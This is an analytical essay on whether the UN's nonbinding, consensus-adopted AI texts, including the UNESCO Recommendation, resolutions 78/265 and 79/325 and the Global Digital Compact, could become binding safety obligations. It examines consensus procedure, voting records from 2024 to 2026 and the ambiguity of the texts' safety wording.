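# Can Nonbinding UN Texts on AI Adopted by Consensus Become Binding Safety Obligations?

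## The UN's texts on AI and what makes an international rule binding

Between November 2021 and August 2025, United Nations (UN) bodies adopted five texts on artificial intelligence (AI) without a vote. The first, on the ethics of AI, came from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The other four came from the General Assembly, where each of the 193 UN member states has one vote. They deal with safe and trustworthy AI, help for countries that lack the means to build or use AI, digital cooperation in general, and a scientific panel and yearly conference on AI. On its own, none of the five obliges a state to make an AI developer do anything.

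Nonbinding UN texts can acquire legal force later, as some did in human rights law and space law. In AI, this possibility matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. UNESCO has described AI business as concentrated in a few countries and a handful of firms, so a duty that bound only a few governments would reach much of the industry. Such a duty might require governments to ensure that developers test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them.

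### Treaty and custom

International law has no parliament. States take on most of their obligations in one of two ways: by joining a treaty, or through custom.

A treaty is a written agreement that states intend to be legally binding. Usually, negotiators settle a text, governments sign it, and each state then ratifies it, meaning it formally consents to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. The treaty enters into force once it has the number of ratifications its terms require. The United Nations Charter of 1945, the UN's founding document, is a treaty, and the UN's original members joined by signing and ratifying it.

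Countries can sign a treaty long before they ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) counts 18 countries and the EU among the convention's signatories, but no ratifications as of March 2026. Although the convention has the form of a treaty, its substantive duties therefore bound nobody at that point.

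Customary international law is unwritten. It binds states because they generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Both are required, and lawyers call the acceptance *opinio juris*. For example, national courts do not try the serving heads of foreign states, and governments believe the law requires this, so it is custom. Governments roll out red carpets for visiting presidents about as regularly, but they don't consider it a legal duty. Custom can bind a state that has signed nothing, so it appeals to people who doubt that the leading AI powers would ever ratify a treaty. A state can avoid being bound by opposing the rule clearly and consistently while it is still forming.

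### What the General Assembly can decide

A General Assembly resolution is neither a treaty nor, on its own, custom. Its legal weight depends on the powers that states gave the Assembly in the Charter, which toward states are mostly powers to recommend. Under Article 10, the Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and "make recommendations" to members or to the Security Council. Under Article 11, it may make recommendations on principles of cooperation on peace and security, including disarmament. Under Article 13, it starts studies and makes recommendations to encourage the "progressive development of international law and its codification", so it has a recognised part in preparing new law, but not in enacting it. Under Article 14, it "may recommend" measures for the peaceful settlement of situations that harm relations between states.

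By contrast, members agree in Article 25 to "accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council", but none of the five texts comes from the Council. In their record of practice for 1985 to 1999, United Nations lawyers list four Council resolutions that invoked Article 25 by name, three of which stressed Iraq's obligation to comply. A substantive decision needs votes from nine of the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The United States and China would therefore both have to at least refrain from vetoing a Council decision on AI safety.

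The Assembly can make binding decisions only about the running of the UN itself. It approves the budget, and under Article 17 members "shall" bear the expenses in the shares it sets. A state whose arrears reach two full years of contributions loses its vote, unless the Assembly finds that it could not pay for reasons beyond its control. The Assembly also adopts its own rules of procedure (Article 21) and may create any subsidiary organs it thinks necessary (Article 22).

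States can give an international body the power to make binding law, as the EU's member states have done. Golpayegani and colleagues explain that an EU regulation applies directly to governments and private companies, without further national legislation, because the EU's treaties provide for it. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is such a regulation. The UN Charter gives the General Assembly no comparable power, and creating one would require amending the Charter.

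### Nonbinding texts and hardening

A nonbinding text, or soft law, is an agreed text whose breach is not in itself a breach of international law, though states may sincerely intend to follow it. Golpayegani and colleagues treat such documents as political commitments and argue that the lack of legal obligation has limited their practical effect. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that many companies, experts and campaigners now take part in AI diplomacy, but states keep the decisive say over the agenda, negotiation and implementation of these commitments. This helps explain why nonbinding texts appeal to governments, since a government can agree to a lot when it alone will judge how far it has complied.

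Hardening is the process by which the content of a nonbinding text becomes a legal obligation. In March 2024, for instance, the Assembly encouraged states to promote measures for testing AI systems and reducing their risks before deployment. A government that ignores this today breaks no rule. The same content would bind if states put it into a treaty and ratified it, or if most of them came to require testing and to regard it as a legal duty. A court might also read it into a duty that states already owe each other. A national parliament might enact it, which would bind companies in that country without creating any obligation between states. In all of these cases, the resolution itself would remain nonbinding.

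### The five texts

The table covers the consensus texts that have AI as their main subject. Many other UN resolutions mention AI in passing, such as those on privacy or on human rights in digital technology. Consensus here means that no state present formally objected, which is weaker than every state agreeing. The General Assembly has put other AI texts to a recorded vote, which publishes each state's yes, no or abstention. These include its first text on military AI, in December 2024.

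| Text | Adopted | Who led | Scope | What it creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 23 November 2021 | UNESCO, with an expert group | Ethics of AI, from research to disposal | Voluntary principles; a duty to report, which rests on UNESCO's Constitution |
| Resolution 78/265 | 21 March 2024 | United States | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for development; non-military only | Principles; no new body |
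| Resolution 78/311 | 1 July 2024 | China | Building AI capacity in developing countries; non-military only | A request for one report by the Secretary-General |
| Global Digital Compact (annex to resolution 79/1) | 22 September 2024 | Sweden and Zambia, as facilitators | Digital cooperation, with AI governance as one part | A decision in principle to set up a panel and a dialogue |
| Resolution 79/325 | 26 August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain, as facilitators | Science and policy discussion on AI; non-military only | The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance |

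UNESCO's members chose a nonbinding form before drafting began. In November 2019 their General Conference, the assembly of all member states, asked for an instrument "in the form of a recommendation". The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (UNESCO, 2022) lets the Conference adopt a recommendation by simple majority but requires a two-thirds majority for a convention, which is a treaty. An expert group wrote the first version in the spring of 2020 and revised it after a public consultation. UNESCO then received comments from 48 member states and two observers (UNESCO, 2021). In the final text, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (UNESCO, 2022), the Conference recommends that members apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", by legislation or otherwise. The text addresses states first, as users of AI and as lawmakers,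 and offers ethical guidance to everyone else involved, including companies.

This text is voluntary, but UNESCO's Constitution, which is a treaty, attaches binding duties to it. Each member must submit a recommendation to its competent national authorities within a year of the close of the session that adopted it, which for the AI text meant by 24 November 2022. Members must also report to UNESCO on the action they have taken. A government could meet both duties by putting the Recommendation before its ministries and then reporting that it had decided to do nothing. Even so, a state that neither submits nor reports is in breach of a treaty. The other four texts carry no equivalent duties.

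UNESCO's *Reflections on the Ethical use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the Recommendation as adopted by member states "by consensus", and another of the agency's publications reports that 193 of them adopted it by acclamation. Golpayegani and colleagues write that 193 countries signed it and that it rests on consensus among all recognised countries. However, states do not sign UNESCO recommendations, and UNESCO's 193 members in 2021 were not the same 193 that make up the UN. The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and followed the drafting only as an observer. It rejoined in 2023, and in July 2025 it announced that it would leave again. Under UNESCO's Constitution, a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after notice is given, in this case 31 December 2026. The United States, home to many leading AI developers, therefore had no part in adopting the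 one text with a reporting duty, and will no longer have that duty once it leaves.

The United States brought AI to the General Assembly as a subject of its own. The draft of resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), had 55 sponsors when it circulated on 11 March 2024. By the time the Assembly adopted it ten days later, more than 120 states had co-sponsored it. Mishra, in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, reported for the UN's news service that it was the Assembly's first resolution on regulating the field. It covers topics including national regulation, risk management, data governance and the labelling of AI-generated content, and it ties nearly all of them to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

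Vice President Kamala Harris called the resolution's adoption "a historic step toward establishing clear international norms". *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note in the American Journal of International Law, credits the resolution with goals, principles and unusually broad support, but finds in it no rules, no process for drafting a binding instrument and no proposal for international governance of AI. The two judgements are compatible if "norms" means shared expectations rather than law.

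The resolution defines safe, secure and trustworthy AI to include only systems "in the non-military domain", so even if the text gains legal force, it will not support rules on AI in weapons or military planning. The Assembly first took up military AI at the session that began in 2024 and adopted its first resolution on it, number 79/239, that December, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. Separating military from non-military AI is awkward for frontier systems, since a hospital and an army can use the same general-purpose model.

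China led the second Assembly resolution, which passed on 1 July 2024 with American support. In ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, described the American text as more general and China's, which had over 140 sponsors, as focused on capacity-building. His description is fair, since the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is about money, training, infrastructure and access for developing countries. It too excludes military uses. Its one concrete product is a request that the Secretary-General report on the particular difficulties those countries face.

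The Global Digital Compact has a longer history and no single national sponsor. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* traces it to a pledge on digital cooperation that member states made for the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020, and to a proposal by the Secretary-General the year after. The Assembly adopted it at the Summit of the Future in September 2024, as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. Most of it covers matters other than AI, such as internet access and data. Its main result for AI was a decision by states that the UN should have a scientific panel and a governance dialogue, with the details left for later.

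### Resolution 79/325: binding inside the UN, advisory outside it

Negotiating the details took most of a year. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page dates the first informal consultation to 17 January 2025 and the first full draft to 19 March, and by mid-May delegates were on their fifth reading. On 26 August the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

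The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. Their main task is to write a yearly "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, drawing on existing research. The Panel presents this report at the Dialogue, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties that lasts up to two days. The Dialogue meets in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, and the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI is one of its seven listed topics.

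These provisions took legal effect inside the UN as soon as the Assembly adopted them, without ratification. The resolution's operative verb is "Establishes", in the present tense, although the UN's press account of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, describes the Assembly as pledging to establish the two bodies. The resolution does not cite an article of the Charter, but the power to create subsidiary organs under Article 22 is the obvious basis. From that day the Secretary-General had an instruction to find candidates, and anyone who wanted a seat had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The United Nations now lists the 40 members by name. A state that disliked the Panel still had to accept its existence and help pay for it, because the Secretariat supports the Panel and the Dialogue "within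 existing resources", which come in part from the budget that all members must fund.

The same resolution does not bind states in the same way. The Assembly "encourages" them to make voluntary contributions. No government has to attend the Dialogue, respond to the Panel's findings or change a law because of them, and the Panel has no right to inspect a company or demand data from one. The provision closest to rule-making concerns the second Dialogue, in 2027. Its two chairs are to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Those understandings will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's eighty-second session, where states may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

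## How adoption without a vote works, and what it leaves on the record

Resolution 79/325 passed by consensus in August 2025, which required only that no delegation in the hall formally object. Two treaties define consensus in almost the same terms. Under a footnote to Article IX:1 of the agreement that set up the World Trade Organization (WTO), members decide by consensus if no member present at the meeting "formally objects to the proposed decision". Article 161(8)(e) of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea defines consensus as "the absence of any formal objection" for the council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep seabed. The UN Charter does not define consensus, but diplomats in New York use the word in the same sense.

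Unanimity is stricter than consensus because it requires every state to say yes. Suppose that of 120 delegations, 50 like a draft, 60 have no strong view, and 10 dislike it but see no point in fighting it. If the 10 stay quiet, the Assembly adopts the draft by consensus. If one of them asks for a vote, the same draft might pass by 50 to 10 with 60 abstentions.

The effect of an objection depends on what happens when consensus fails. The seabed council can take some decisions only by consensus, so a single member can block them. Its president has 14 days to find out whether any member would formally object and, if so, must convene a conciliation committee of up to nine members. If the committee fails, it must report why the proposal was opposed. WTO members can vote when they don't reach consensus, but they almost never do. The General Assembly votes readily. Under Article 18 of the Charter,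 most resolutions need only a majority of the states voting yes or no, while important questions such as peace and security need two-thirds. A state that objects in the Assembly can therefore prevent consensus, but it will usually lose the vote that follows.

### From the first draft to the gavel

Sometimes a state sponsors a text of its own, as the United States did with resolution 78/265 and China with 78/311, and decides which requested changes to accept. For delicate subjects, the President of the General Assembly often asks two ambassadors to act as co-facilitators instead. Costa Rica and Spain filled this role for resolution 79/325. Co-facilitators have no national draft to defend, and their job is to find wording that nobody will oppose.

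Governments then negotiate in informal consultations, which produce no official record. Many bargain through blocs. Kenya, for example, represented the Group of 77, the largest alliance of developing countries, throughout the eight months of talks on resolution 79/325. Later readers can sometimes compare successive drafts, but they usually can't tell which government gave way on a phrase or what it got in return.

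When the wording looks nearly settled, the facilitators may put it under a silence procedure. They circulate the text with a deadline, commonly one to three days away, and treat it as agreed if nobody writes in to object. A delegation that objects "breaks silence" and reopens the talks. The Assembly also adopted resolutions this way in 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates out of the hall. Silence counts as agreement whether a ministry checked every line or a small mission missed the email.

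The draft then receives a document number, and other states may co-sponsor it. Co-sponsoring, unlike staying silent, puts a state's active support on record. A week before the Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, the EU diplomatic service's *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (EEAS, 2024) listed governments that backed the American draft, among them Argentina, India, Israel and Kenya. Resolution 79/325 has no such list. The United Nations' *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the library entry for that resolution's draft, names only the President of the General Assembly as submitter, so the sponsorship does not show which governments actively wanted an AI panel.

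At the meeting, the President asks whether the Assembly wishes to adopt the draft, pauses, and brings down the gavel. Before the gavel falls, any delegation can ask for a recorded vote without giving a reason or finding another state to support the request. If one does, delegates press a button for yes, no or abstention, and the UN publishes how each country voted.

Many drafts go through adoption twice, first in one of the Assembly's six main committees and then in the plenary, although the same 193 states sit in both. The First Committee handles disarmament and the Second handles economic questions. An automatic UN transcript of a Second Committee meeting in November 2025 shows the routine when consensus fails. The EU had proposed an amendment to a trade resolution, and the rules required the committee to decide on the amendment first. The amendment failed, 54 to 103. The chair then announced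 that a delegation had requested a vote on the whole text, and states explained their positions before and after voting.

States can also adopt a text without a vote after openly disagreeing over it. At the Summit of the Future in September 2024, Russia proposed a late amendment to the Pact for the Future, to which the Global Digital Compact is annexed. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and the Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote. The Compact's adoption without a vote doesn't show that Russia and six other governments had just voted against that motion.

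### Explanations of position

A state that lets a text be adopted without a vote can still record its disagreement in an explanation of position, a short statement made before or after adoption. If there is a vote, the statement is called an explanation of vote. In the Second Committee, these statements are limited to three minutes, and sponsors may not give one on their own draft.

These statements vary in how much they reject, and the most precise ones name specific paragraphs. In its *Explanation of vote* from the First Committee's 2025 session, the United States joined consensus on a resolution about cybersecurity talks but dissociated itself from five numbered paragraphs of the report those talks had produced. A state can also reject a whole resolution without calling a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolutions on UN Cooperation with Parliaments*, the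 United States dissociated itself in July 2025 from an entire resolution creating an international day for landlocked developing countries, which the Assembly adopted with no vote reported.

Argentina's statement, by contrast, was the vaguest. At the November 2025 meeting, its delegate dissociated Argentina from every paragraph "not aligned with our country's foreign policy" and promised a note with the details. Until the note arrives, it is unclear which paragraphs those are.

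A state can also express such reservations when it votes yes. India voted for the trade resolution but dissociated itself from three of its paragraphs, and Russia voted for it but rejected one. Both asked for their statements to appear in the record of the meeting, as did several other delegations. These statements do not change the resolution, but they make it harder to argue later that a state agreed to the wording it objected to.

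Some of these statements directly address legal force. Argentina's delegate described the 2030 Agenda, the UN development plan that contains the Sustainable Development Goals, as nonbinding aspirations that each state may interpret freely. The delegate added that Argentina had withdrawn from the Pact for the Future and its annexes, which include the Global Digital Compact. The Assembly has no procedure for withdrawing from a resolution, but the statement is clear evidence of what Argentina accepts. The same government had publicly backed the first AI resolution in March 2024.

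The statements on the AI texts were mostly praise. When resolution 78/265 was adopted, the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Assembly that all 193 members had spoken "in one voice". She was describing unanimity, which adoption without a vote cannot establish. On resolution 79/325, the United Nations reported that Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus and said it "sends a strong signal to the world". Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77, was more cautious. It said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks but had not compromised on its core priorities, notably capacity-building and a real part in AI processes. Neither bloc suggested that the text had created, or would create, legal duties for states.

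### What silence and votes can show

Adoption without a vote establishes that no state in the room formally objected at that moment, but not that all 193 members were present, that those present liked the text, or that they thought it reflected law. Whether silence can ever help prove a customary rule is a separate question, but any answer has to start from this limited record.

A state's silence means more if it plainly could have objected. On the morning the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, the United States demanded a vote on cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it, 114 to 1. The American delegation was therefore present and willing to vote alone. The UN's account of the meeting mentions no American objection to the AI text. This is good evidence that the United States chose to let the resolution pass, but much weaker evidence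 of why. The delegation may have had what it wanted from the negotiations, or may have judged that an advisory panel was not worth opposing.

A recorded vote shows how each state voted. It also shows which states took no part, and adoption by consensus leaves no record of that. When the Assembly appointed the AI panel's members in February 2026, 121 states voted or abstained, and the other 72 did not take part.

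Recorded votes have errors too. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) gives each state's vote, followed by notes on how some delegations had meant to vote. On a resolution about external debt, it lists three votes against, from Argentina, Grenada and the United States, but Grenada later said it had intended to vote in favour.

A state votes on a whole text, and its reasons may have little to do with most of the content. A Russian draft on AI governance from November 2026 includes a sentence that states should respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Resolution 78/265, which passed without a vote, has almost the same sentence. Fifty-seven states voted against the Russian draft, but that doesn't show they had turned against human rights in AI. Separate votes on single paragraphs, which states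 can request, are better evidence of what they think of particular wording.

### The voting record on AI, 2024 to 2026

The table gives the main General Assembly decisions on AI since 2024. Figures are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Date | Decision | Result | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution 78/265 on safe and trustworthy AI | No vote | Lead sponsor |
| July 2024 | Resolution 78/311 on AI capacity-building | No vote | Supported |
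| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | No vote | No objection |
| December 2024 | Resolution 79/239 on military AI | 159–2–5 | Yes |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 on the Panel and the Dialogue | No vote | No objection reported |
| Late 2025 | AI in nuclear command and control | 118–9–44 | No |
| Late 2025 | Resolution 80/58 on military AI | 167–5–5 | No |
| Late 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | No |
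| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's 40 members | 117–2–2 | No; requested the vote |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on AI governance, committee stage | 79–57–47 | Objected |

The United States did not block resolution 79/325 in August 2025. But a month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The United States then voted against three military texts.

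Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States had voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024. The new resolution contained little that could bind anyone. It urged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI, and set up three days of informal exchanges in 2026. The United States nevertheless said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", and described the resolution as a step toward a global regime that would control both the technology and American soldiers. It welcomed talks with other countries, but only outside the UN. The United States therefore objected to where such meetings might lead, and an assurance that the text was nonbinding would not have answered that objection.

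The published votes on military AI also show where the countries with the most at stake stood. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names the nine states that opposed the text demanding that humans keep control of nuclear command systems. They include France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, as well as North Korea and Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. The text received 118 votes in favour, but many of the governments that have such weapons voted against it. Adoption without a vote would have made their opposition much harder to see. On autonomous weapons, China abstained while Russia and the United States voted no.

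In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote even though the Assembly was only appointing members to an existing panel. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that the US representative registered a "strong objection" to the establishment of the Panel "as currently constituted", and called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and leave alone technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

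The phrase "as currently constituted" leaves some room for a differently designed panel, but the complaint about the UN's competence applies to any body the Assembly might create on the subject. The objection came nearly six months after the United States had let the Panel's founding resolution pass, and the Assembly still appointed all 40 members. Just after the August adoption, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) had described the consensus as reflecting "broad support from the international community" and a commitment to shared principles. The February vote confirms the broad support, but it also shows that the United States, home to many of the leading AI developers, did not share the commitment.

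The two abstentions came from Tunisia and Ukraine. Ukraine's delegate said his country supported the Panel but had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated, whom he linked to a Russian state-owned bank. Without this explanation, someone reading the vote might have thought Ukraine doubted the UN's work on AI.

Reasons matter even more for the Russian draft of November 2026, which the Second Committee approved in a divided vote. The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI for development, and deals with support for the Panel and the Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which follows a UN press release, gives the result as 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives 42 abstentions and names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea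 and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The plenary is due to take up the draft in December 2026.

Many of the 57 opponents supported the Panel. In February, the EU welcomed it in a statement that Australia, Canada, Norway, Switzerland and others joined. All of them opposed the Russian text in November. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy (probably the review of the Global Digital Compact due in 2027) before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

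Russia answered that it was not creating duplicate processes, and its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western states of using procedural excuses to delay important decisions. Mexico voted yes but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia, which had co-facilitated the Global Digital Compact, abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the second Dialogue.

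The United Kingdom correctly concluded that the text did not have consensus. But the tally is not a count of states for and against UN governance of AI, because the two sides disagreed largely over Russia's draft and its timing. The United States has publicly stated its reasons for opposing a UN role, and most of the states that voted with it in November do not share them.

### The wider decline of consensus

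AI is one of many subjects on which the Assembly now votes more often. Of the 63 texts that the First Committee approved in 2025, only 14 passed without a vote. Delegations requested 160 votes in all, including votes on parts of texts. The First Committee handles disarmament, which has always divided governments, so the change in the Second Committee is better evidence of the trend. In 2023, the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions* highlighted a vote on only one text from the committee's final day, on tax cooperation. A year later, the United Nations reported, the committee's rapporteur told the Assembly that consensus had been harder to reach than in earlier sessions.

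By November 2026, votes had become the norm. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports that the committee voted on nine of the twelve drafts in one batch. In the next batch, which included the Russian text on AI, the committee voted on twelve of thirteen. The only draft in that batch to pass without a vote concerned the UN's own development work.

Most of these votes differ sharply from the one on the Russian draft. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly, 80th session* (2026), a table of resolutions and results, lists votes of 182 to 1 for a text on cooperation among developing countries and 178 to 1 for one on mountain development. In the official list of the Second Committee's 2025 votes, a resolution on consumer product safety passed by 171 to 2, with only Israel and the United States against. The American delegation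 had told the committee that it intended to disengage from most of its resolutions that year, saying they recycled old disputes and did nothing for peace and security. One government can therefore end consensus on dozens of subjects while nearly every other state still agrees. A drop in the number of texts adopted without a vote shows that objecting has become more common, but only in some cases does it show that the membership has split.

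The Assembly also still adopts some resolutions without a vote. The Swiss table shows no vote on any of the fourteen legal resolutions the Assembly adopted from its Sixth Committee on 15 December 2025, or on the UN's 2026 budget two weeks later.

The Assembly also reached consensus on digital policy on 17 December 2025, when it adopted resolution 80/173 without a vote. The resolution is the outcome of the 20-year anniversary review (known as WSIS+20) of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference on internet access and governance held in 2003 and 2005. The next day, the Assembly voted 174 to 3 to adopt a resolution on human rights and digital technologies.

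Co-facilitators negotiated the WSIS+20 text, the Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325, whereas the AI draft that split the Second Committee was one country's project. Neutral drafting may make it easier to avoid a vote, but it is not essential, since the United States and China each got their own AI texts adopted without one in 2024. It also did not prevent a vote on the Panel once its members were named.

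## How vague wording secures agreement, and who later decides what it means

Co-facilitators often get wording that nobody will oppose by deliberately leaving the disputed point open, a practice diplomats call constructive ambiguity. The negotiators usually know, or strongly suspect, that the other side reads the words differently, but they prefer an ambiguous text to no text.

### How the disagreement moves

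Suppose one group of governments wants a duty to test AI models before release, and another wants each government to decide for itself. The facilitators propose "appropriate testing". The first group takes this to mean that powerful models must always be tested, while the second thinks it lets a government decide that no testing is appropriate. Both can defend the phrase at home, and the Assembly adopts it without a vote.

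The dispute over what "appropriate" means resumes when one government lets a company release an untested model and another complains. A court, a later meeting of the same states, or a ministry in each capital may then define the word, making the choice that the negotiators avoided. Sometimes nobody has the authority to decide, and both interpretations remain in use.

The best-known example is Security Council resolution 242, adopted unanimously in 1967 after the Six-Day War. The English text called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French version has *des territoires occupés*, which normally means "from the occupied territories". Israel argued that, because the English text lacked "the", it did not have to leave all of them, while Arab governments read the resolution as requiring full withdrawal. The resolution became a basis for later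 peace talks, but both readings persist.

Binding treaties also use vague wording. Fischhendler (2008), in *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, studies ambiguity in treaty design through the water agreement between Israel and Jordan. He notes that many agreements on shared natural resources are unclear about deliveries in a crisis or about who pays, and may even combine contradictory principles. The Israeli-Jordanian agreement, part of the 1994 peace treaty, had no rule for drought. When a severe drought came in 1999, the two governments quarrelled over how much water Israel owed.

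Some vague wording is unavoidable. Papić (2021), in *In Defense of Uncertainty*, argues that indeterminate rules are not a defect of international law, because states have different interests and some subjects are too complex for exact rules. Both reasons apply to AI. A precise definition of a dangerous model written in early 2024 would probably have been out of date within two years. Some of the vague wording in the AI texts therefore reflects uncertainty about the technology and some reflects disagreement between governments, but the finished text seldom shows which.

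### The safety wording, phrase by phrase

Resolution 78/265 contains most of the safety language in the UN's AI texts, including the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in its title. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* traces the phrase to an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers of powerful systems to share safety test results with the US government, and it directed federal agencies to set standards and create tests. The Assembly adopted the phrase without these requirements, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

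The UN General Assembly wrote its own definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems, which lists nine qualities: human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and international law, privacy preserving, oriented toward sustainable development, and responsible. The list doesn't mention dangerous capabilities or human control. A government worried about frontier AI could still argue that a model that competently helps someone build a biological weapon fails the definition because it is neither ethical nor responsible.

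Another government could cite paragraph 2, where the Assembly stresses that the standard should "promote, not hinder" digital transformation and equitable access to its benefits. On that reading, export controls on AI chips, or a company's refusal to offer a dangerous model in poorer countries, might depart from the standard. A court could not decide a case on the standard alone, because its nine qualities have no minimum levels and are not ranked. At most, judges could use it as a statement of purpose to help interpret a more exact rule.

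The strongest wording is in paragraph 5, where the Assembly calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of two kinds of AI system. The first is any system that is "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, strongly commends this language in *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*. Campaigners can read it as a call to ban whole categories of product, such as live facial recognition in public places.

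The literal reading is much narrower. A general-purpose model almost always has some lawful use, so it is not "impossible" to operate lawfully, even if some customers misuse it. The paragraph also covers only "use". The preamble lists design, development, testing, deployment and sale as separate stages of an AI system's life cycle, so the drafters could have included them here. A company that trains a dangerous model but never deploys it is probably outside the paragraph.

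A court could apply this first condition, because human rights law already has treaties, judges and precedents. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a peaceful demonstrator's right to private life by using facial recognition to identify and locate him. The Court relied on the European Convention on Human Rights and didn't need a UN text about AI. Where such a treaty exists, this half of the paragraph adds little. States that have ratified different treaties can disagree about what "international human rights law" requires of them. The United States, for example, has never ratified the UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, and China has never ratified the one on civil and political rights.

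The second kind is systems that "pose undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights". This goes further, since it could cover a system that has not yet harmed anyone. It is also the most promising phrase for frontier AI, because a model that makes mass killing easier threatens the right to life. But the Assembly doesn't say what a risk should be compared with to decide whether it is "undue". A safety researcher might consider any appreciable chance of mass death undue, while an industry ministry might count the developer's safeguards, weigh the remaining risk against the economic benefits, and decide that it is acceptable.

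Judges already apply similarly vague wording. A WTO agreement forbids technical regulations that create "unnecessary obstacles" to trade, and trade tribunals have ruled on whether particular product rules do so. The tribunals have a binding treaty, a list of legitimate aims to weigh, and evidence from both sides. A court with equivalent material on AI could decide what "undue risks" means, though governments would find the result hard to predict.

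Even UN texts use "human oversight" in different senses. In paragraph 6(k) of resolution 78/265, it applies to systems that make or support decisions affecting users. The Assembly's examples are review of automated decisions, a human alternative where appropriate, or effective redress for people harmed by a decision. A bank could satisfy this by letting customers appeal after software refuses them a loan. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation uses the term more broadly, to include public oversight of AI as well as oversight by individuals, and adds that, as a rule, people should not cede life and death decisions to AI.

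Neither text clearly covers what many safety researchers mean by oversight, which is people's ability to monitor and stop a capable system while it is acting. The EU's AI Act comes much closer by requiring that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure. A court could check whether a product has such a control, but could not easily check whether a state has "promoted" human oversight, since almost any public statement in its favour would count.

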